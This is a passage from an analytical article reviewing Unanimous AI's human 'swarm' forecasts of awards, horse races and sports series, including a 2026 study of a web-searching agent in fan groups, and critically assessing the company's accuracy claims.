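The false claim about Trump may have grown out of the company's own headlines. In December 2015 it published *A Swarm Intelligence Predicted the Rise of Donald Trump* (2015), which recalls that a group of 100 had named Trump as Clinton's strongest challenger months earlier, when much of the press still dismissed him. The group was perceptive about the Republican race, but it did not predict that he would beat Clinton. In November 2017, a heading on the company's site referred to the "AI that predicted Trump's 2016 win". The text below it makes clear that the win was Person of the Year,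 but a hurried reader could easily think it meant the election.

### Time's Person of the Year

On December 6, 2016, Unanimous AI (2016) published a forecast that Trump would be Time's Person of the Year. The forecast came from 75 randomly selected people, who started with Time's list of candidates and repeatedly removed the least likely one. *Swarm AI Predicts Donald Trump Will Win TIME's Person of the Year* (2016) shows that the last three were Clinton, Trump and the British politician Nigel Farage. Time announced the next day that it had chosen Trump.

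*SWARM picked TRUMP, while the POLLS failed again…* (2016) presented this as a victory over Time's online readers' poll, which drew hundreds of thousands of votes and used IBM's Watson software. The Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, led that poll with 18 percent, against 7 percent for Trump. But a readers' poll mostly records whom readers like, while Time's editors make the choice. Unanimous AI recognized the difference a year later, when it explained that it had asked its group "not to vote on their favorite" but to make predictions.

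A better comparison is with Time's past choices. The magazine had chosen the winner of the presidential election in 11 of the 22 election years from 1928 to 2012, including the last four. Trump had also been runner-up in 2015. Anyone who named the president-elect would have made the same forecast, with a good chance of being right. VanillaPlus' *Forget traditional big data analytics, welcome to swarm intelligence* conceded that the question may not have been much of a "brain twister".

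The 2017 choice was more open, and the group's answer changed. In November, Futurism's *Artificial “Swarm Intelligence” Says Vladimir Putin Will be TIME’s Person* (2017) reported that the group had picked Putin, with Trump second and the #MeToo campaign against sexual harassment third. Rosenberg later said that a new session on November 24 gave #MeToo a 59 percent chance. The company's page *AI Predicts TIME’s Person of the Year* (2017), dated November 29, had #MeToo first and noted that Putin had led earlier in the month. In the final session, on December 1, 60 adults put #MeToo first and left Putin out of the top four. On December 6, Time named "The Silence Breakers", the people behind #MeToo.

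The final forecast was a success, since prediction markets had favored the French president, Emmanuel Macron, as late as November 29. Futurism's first article had said that an update would follow by December 4, so the company did not invent it after learning the answer. Changing a forecast as news comes in is sensible, but a fair record would count the November forecast as a miss and the December one as a hit.

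The coverage mostly counted only the correct prediction. Futurism added a note about #MeToo to the top of its Putin article and then published *A Swarm Intelligence Correctly Predicted TIME's Person of the Year* (2017), which treats the change as evidence that the system can adapt. The company's press release, *Swarm AI® Correctly Predicts TIME's 2017 Person of the Year* (2017), claims a second correct prediction in a row and does not mention Putin.

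### How separate forecasts became a streak

In a press release on December 22, 2016, Unanimous AI (2016) summed up the year as a "remarkable streak of accurate predictions". It opened with Trump's election as an example of how experts had struggled, without adding that its own groups had expected Clinton to win. In order, the year's forecasts looked like this:

| Published in 2016 | Forecast | Result | In the year-end list |
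|---|---|---|---|
| February | 20 Super Bowl side bets | 13 of 19 right | Yes |
| February | 17 Oscars | 13 right | Yes |
| May | First four in the Derby | All right | Yes |
| June | Clinton to become president | Wrong | No |
| August | Baseball playoffs and World Series | Nine of ten teams, both finalists and champion right | Yes, without the missed team |
| Early November | Clinton to win the election "by a little" | Wrong | No |
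| November 8 | Clinton to win the popular vote by 3.7 points | Right winner, margin too large | No |
| December | Trump as Person of the Year | Right | Yes |

The list also included hockey's Stanley Cup, which the news site CNET had asked the company to predict, and a quarter-point rise in US interest rates. The company acknowledged that a rise was widely expected, but wrote that many had expected a larger one. It gave the scores for the Oscars and the side bets, and acknowledged that the World Series had gone to seven games.

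The company's accounts of its predictions tended to become more favorable over time. In October it wrote that its hockey group had "outperformed the experts" on the length of each series, but by December it was saying that the group had predicted the exact number of games. It later described the people who had entered the Super Bowl contest as "randomly selected football fans". Its $20 Derby ticket paid $10,842, but it reported the amount as $11,700 in the October release, $11,800 in November, $10,800 on December 6 and $11,800 again on December 22.

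Reporters then left out how many of the predictions had been correct. Futurism (2016) wrote of "correct forecasts of the Super Bowl, the Oscars, the Stanley Cup", although the groups had missed about a third of the side bets and a quarter of the Oscars. A later Digital Trends article on sports betting listed the 2017 Super Bowl score, the 2015 Oscars and the 2016 Derby together, in the wrong order.

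The company also claimed in 2018 to have beaten the experts at the Oscars for the third year in a row. That streak has to include 2016, when Variety's staff did better. Unanimous AI (2020) claimed a fourth year in a row, but by the earlier count it should have been the fifth, so one year, perhaps 2019, seems to be missing.

None of these lists includes the total number of forecasts the company made. The company said in a November 2016 release that more than 250,000 questions had been answered on UNU that year, though most were presumably not forecasts. Rosenberg mentioned "the hundreds of predictions we do each year" to Futurism in 2017, while the year-end list for 2016 contains seven.

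## Tests on later races and on long series of games

### The 2016 Preakness

After the Derby, TechRepublic asked for a forecast of the Preakness Stakes, run in Baltimore two weeks later. This time Unanimous AI told Reese to form a group herself. According to the company, she gathered friends and colleagues with "some knowledge" of racing, who held several sessions on UNU and found the race too uncertain for a superfecta. They gave Exaggerator, who had finished second in the Derby, a 32 percent chance of an upset win.

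TechRepublic turned their answers into four "boxed" trifectas, each a bet on all six orders in which three horses can take the first three places. Every box contained Nyquist and Exaggerator, plus one of Cherry Wine, Uncle Lino, Collected or Stradivari. Exaggerator won on a sloppy track, with Cherry Wine second and Nyquist third, so the box with Cherry Wine won. At $1 per order, the four boxes cost $24 and returned $73.10, a profit of 205 percent, so the company's claim of a "200% return" was accurate.

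This was a good forecast, though an easier one than the Derby. Only 11 horses ran, Nyquist and Exaggerator were far ahead of the others in the betting, and the bets covered 24 finishing orders. The most valuable choice was Cherry Wine, who started at 17.3–1. The group also rated Exaggerator more highly than the public, whose bets implied he had about a 23 percent chance of winning after allowing for the takeout.

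### The 2017 Kentucky Derby

For the next Derby, Churchill Downs made the company an official partner and supplied expert handicappers, including the national handicapping champion Mike Beychok, Ed DeRosa of the betting site TwinSpires, and Finley. Finley put the number of experts at 23, but BizTech's *Kentucky Derby 2017* (2017) counted 17 participants, including a CNET reporter. TwinSpires set up a $10,000 betting pool, and DeRosa's job was to turn the group's forecast into bets. PRWeb's *Kentucky Derby Introduces a Modern Twist* (2017) invited the public to join the pool for as little as $10.

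The group met on May 3, three days before the race, and eliminated horses round by round as in 2016. Unanimous AI reported that it had to ask some questions repeatedly before the group reached a decision.

| UNU's pick | UNU's chance of a top-four finish | Final odds | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Classic Empire | 85% | 6.8–1 | 4th |
| 2. McCraken | 85% | 6.9–1 | 8th |
| 3. Irish War Cry | 75% | 4.8–1 | 10th |
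| 4. Always Dreaming | 65% | 4.7–1 | 1st |

As in 2016, the group's four horses were the public's four favorites, but the public ranked the winner first and the group ranked him fourth. The group was also overconfident. Its percentages add up to 3.1, so it expected about three of its four horses to finish in the top four, but two did. Harville's formula, applied to the final odds, gives an expected number of about 1.8.

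A $1 superfecta on the 2017 Kentucky Derby paid $75,974.50, according to Equibase's official chart (2017). If the takeout was still 22 percent, bettors had put about $134 on the winning order, compared with $15,700 the year before.

Unanimous AI's *Swarming the Kentucky Derby* defended the forecast on the grounds that the group had named two of the first four finishers, while its members had named only 1.6 on average. Anyone who picked the four favorites would also have named two. Since the group could only score a whole number, a lead of 0.4 in one race means very little.

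The company also claimed that the betting pool would have won the superfecta if Lookin At Lee and Battle of Midway, who finished second and third, had swapped places. A winning ticket would then have needed Lookin At Lee in third. By the company's own account, no expert had put him in the top five, and he was missing from the group's ranking of 11 horses. In the same post, the company blamed his absence for the pool's loss. The claim could still be true if DeRosa bought tickets that covered every horse for third place, but the post does not mention any. If he did, the near miss would have come from how he bet rather than from the group's predictions.

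The group did better with outsiders than its top four picks suggest. Slashdot's *Swarm AI Spectacularly Fails To Predict Kentucky Derby Winners A Second Time* (2017) lists four longshots that the group thought could finish in the top four. One was Battle of Midway, who finished third at 40–1, and two others came fifth and sixth. The company noted that the group's full ranking contained four of the first five finishers. That ranking had 11 horses, more than half the field, and 11 drawn at random would include at least four of the first five about 22 percent of the time.

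The press disagreed about the 2017 result. Morris, in Fortune, called it a failure and said the company seemed to accept that it "essentially got lucky" in 2016. He based this on the company's remark that some outcomes are unpredictable, but that remark was about 2017, so the company conceded less than he suggested. Sports Illustrated's *Kentucky Derby introduces artificial intelligence to predict race outcome* repeated the near-miss claim and praised the technology, but did not mention where the group's top picks had finished. Before the race, TechRepublic had warned that the 2017 Derby was more of a toss-up than the "top-heavy" 2016 one.

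The payouts support TechRepublic's explanation. Horse Racing Nation's *The big hit* found that the Derby superfecta had paid an average of $56,746 over ten years, and that the $542 paid in 2016 was the lowest. Finley, who took part in the 2017 session, also told readers that the method was not designed to find longshots. A group that tends to agree on the favorites will do well in a year like 2016 and badly in most others.

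### College football, hockey and other long series

Even an excellent forecaster will miss most superfectas, so a few races cannot show whether a group has skill. The company has also tested its groups on series of games, where luck matters less as the number of games grows.

The first of these tests covered college football's bowl games at the end of the 2015 season. Unanimous AI's *75 Fans crush ESPN's predictions by using Swarm A.I* describes how the company surveyed 75 fans from Reddit individually and then had them answer together on UNU. The fans picked nine games against the spread, the points margin that bookmakers set to make both sides of a bet about equally likely to win. The group got 6 right, ESPN's experts 5 and the average fan 4.64. The group also correctly picked Alabama to win the championship.

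The company's later papers, including *Amplifying Prediction Accuracy using Swarm A.I* (2017), describe this as ten games against the spread, with the group right 70 percent of the time and individuals 50 percent. The total is ten only if it includes the championship pick, which was a choice of winner without a spread.

Luck could easily explain even 7 correct picks out of 10. If each pick is a coin toss, ten picks have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely outcomes. Of these, 120 have exactly 7 right, 45 have 8, 10 have 9 and 1 has all 10, so the chance of getting at least 7 right is 176 in 1,024, or 17 percent. The chance of getting at least 6 right out of 9 is 25 percent. The same 70 percent success rate over 100 games would be strong evidence of skill, because someone tossing a coin would get 70 or more right only about once in 25,000 tries.

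In *Artificial Swarm Intelligence vs Vegas Betting Markets*, Rosenberg and Willcox (2018) report a much larger study by the company, which forecast 200 National Hockey League games, ten a week for 20 weeks. Each week they paid 25 to 36 fans $3 each to predict all ten games and then choose the surest winner as the "pick of the week". The software had changed since 2016 and now weighted members differently depending on how stubbornly or erratically they moved their magnets.

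The groups got 61 percent of the 200 games right, while the Las Vegas odds implied that their picks would win 55 percent of the time. Rosenberg and Willcox put the probability of doing this well by chance at 6.65 percent, just above the conventional 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The picks of the week did better, at 85 percent against an expected 62 percent, but there were only 20 of them. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 85 percent as the result for all 200 games.

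The paper also seems to overstate how unlikely it was to get 17 of the 20 picks of the week right, giving a probability of 0.57 percent. If each pick had a 62 percent chance of winning, the chance of at least 17 correct is about 2.4 percent. The chance of at least 18 is 0.6 percent, so the calculation may have left out 17 itself. The hockey results are still better evidence of skill than the bowl games. A simulated bettor who put 15 percent of a $100 bankroll on each pick of the week finished with $270, and one who spread the same share over all ten games finished with $122.

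Groups also did well in two other series of games. Unanimous AI's *Swarm AI technology + Neural Networks beat Vegas in season-long study* (2019) reports a 25 percent return on simulated bets on 238 professional basketball games. In a test on 50 English soccer matches, fans were 31 percent more accurate as a group than individually. Digital Trends credited the soccer study to Oxford researchers, but Rosenberg and Willcox cite a paper by Baltaxe, Rosenberg and Pescetelli. Baltaxe and Rosenberg worked for Unanimous AI.

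The longest series covers four seasons of professional football. In *"Human Swarms" of Novice Sports Fans Beat Professional Handicappers*, Schumann, Rosenberg and Willcox (2023) report that about 24 fans a week forecast 1,027 games against the spread with 62.5 percent accuracy, compared with about 55 percent for professional bettors. They calculate that a bettor who is right 55 percent of the time would do this well only 0.2 percent of the time.

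The 62.5 percent figure is the success rate of 368 bets that Schumann and colleagues selected using four rules. It does not measure how often the fans were right, because some of the rules called for betting against the group. One rule was to bet against whichever pick had the most support, on the theory that the fans were overconfident about it. Another was to bet on an underdog that the group chose, but only if its support was below 67.5 percent. Schumann and colleagues do not report the group's accuracy over all 1,027 games, or say whether they fixed the rules before the first season. If they chose the rules after seeing some of the results, the rules would fit those games better than future ones. The bets won more than 60 percent of the time in every season, which is impressive if the rules were set beforehand.

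The rule against the most popular pick also fits poorly with the hockey study, where the pick the group trusted most was the best one to back. Data Colada, a blog by behavioral researchers, offers a possible reason why football fans' confidence could mislead. Inexperienced bettors choose favorites against the spread too often because they first think about who will win and then fail to adjust for the margin, and combining their picks cannot cancel out an error that most of them share.

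People from the company wrote or co-wrote all of these studies, and no outside team seems to have repeated the sports tests. The closest thing to an independent check is a master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, *The wisdom of the crowd versus the power of the swarm* (Magoulas, 2023), for which the company provided access to its platform and training. Participants estimated percentages in general-knowledge questions, first alone and then together, using a slider instead of a puck. The groups were more accurate than the average of the separate answers, but having already considered each question alone may have helped them, and the thesis did not test forecasts. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, cite the hockey study, but their own experiment averages estimates from chatbots.

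### From the puck to group chat

The company's latest sports study, from 2026, uses its chat platform, Thinkscape. UNU's members in 2016 could pull on the puck but could not talk to one another. On Thinkscape, people discuss the question in small groups. The software infers from their messages how strongly each person supports each answer, then averages their positions to get the group's forecast. The company can also add AI agents to the conversation.

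In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) tested a proactive scouting agent on 34 Major League Baseball games in August. Three of the four authors work for Unanimous AI and the fourth is at Carnegie Mellon University. They recruited baseball fans through the survey company Prolific and put them in groups of four or five, which had four and a half minutes for each question. Half the groups had an agent that followed the discussion, searched the web for missing facts and posted them without being asked. The researchers switched the agent to the other groups after every question so that differences between the groups would not distort the comparison.

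In one discussion, a group doubted San Francisco's chances against Boston, and the agent pointed out that San Francisco's pitcher had done well in recent games. The group became less sure of Boston but still picked it to win by one or two runs, and Boston won by two.

| Question | Groups | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Accuracy implied by the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | With agent | 42 | 13 | 76.4% | 56.2% |
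| Winner | People only | 33 | 22 | 60.0% | 55.1% |
| Total runs | With agent | 21 | 30 | 41.2% | 50.6% |
| Total runs | People only | 22 | 27 | 44.9% | 52.8% |

The agent raised accuracy in picking winners from 60.0 to 76.4 percent and reduced the average error in the forecasts, which included the winning margin, by 25 percent. It did not help the groups predict whether the two teams' combined runs would be above or below the Las Vegas line, and both sets of groups did worse than a coin toss on this bet. Schumann and colleagues suggest that the fans knew too little about this kind of bet to use the facts.

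The agent probably did more than steer the groups towards the favorites. If that were all it did, the odds would have implied a clearly higher accuracy for the groups it joined than for those it didn't, but the two figures for picking winners differ by only about one percentage point.

The comparison with Las Vegas is less reliable than the comparison between groups. Several groups forecast each game, so one upset could make all of them wrong, and the 55 results in each of the first two rows come from at most 34 games. The authors allowed for this when they measured the reduction in error. But their figure of 0.2 percent for the probability of beating the odds by so much matches a calculation that treats all 55 forecasts as independent. Bettors could also look up the same facts as the agent, so a lasting advantage of 20 percentage points over the odds would be surprising.

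Every year, journalists now ask chatbots for Derby picks that don't involve a group of people. Slashdot (2026) described the AI picks for 2023, 2024 and 2025 as "pretty bad". In 2026, USA Today asked Microsoft's Copilot, which chose Further Ado, also the favorite of many oddsmakers. Further Ado finished 11th. The winner was Golden Tempo, a 24–1 outsider that Copilot had predicted would finish 13th.
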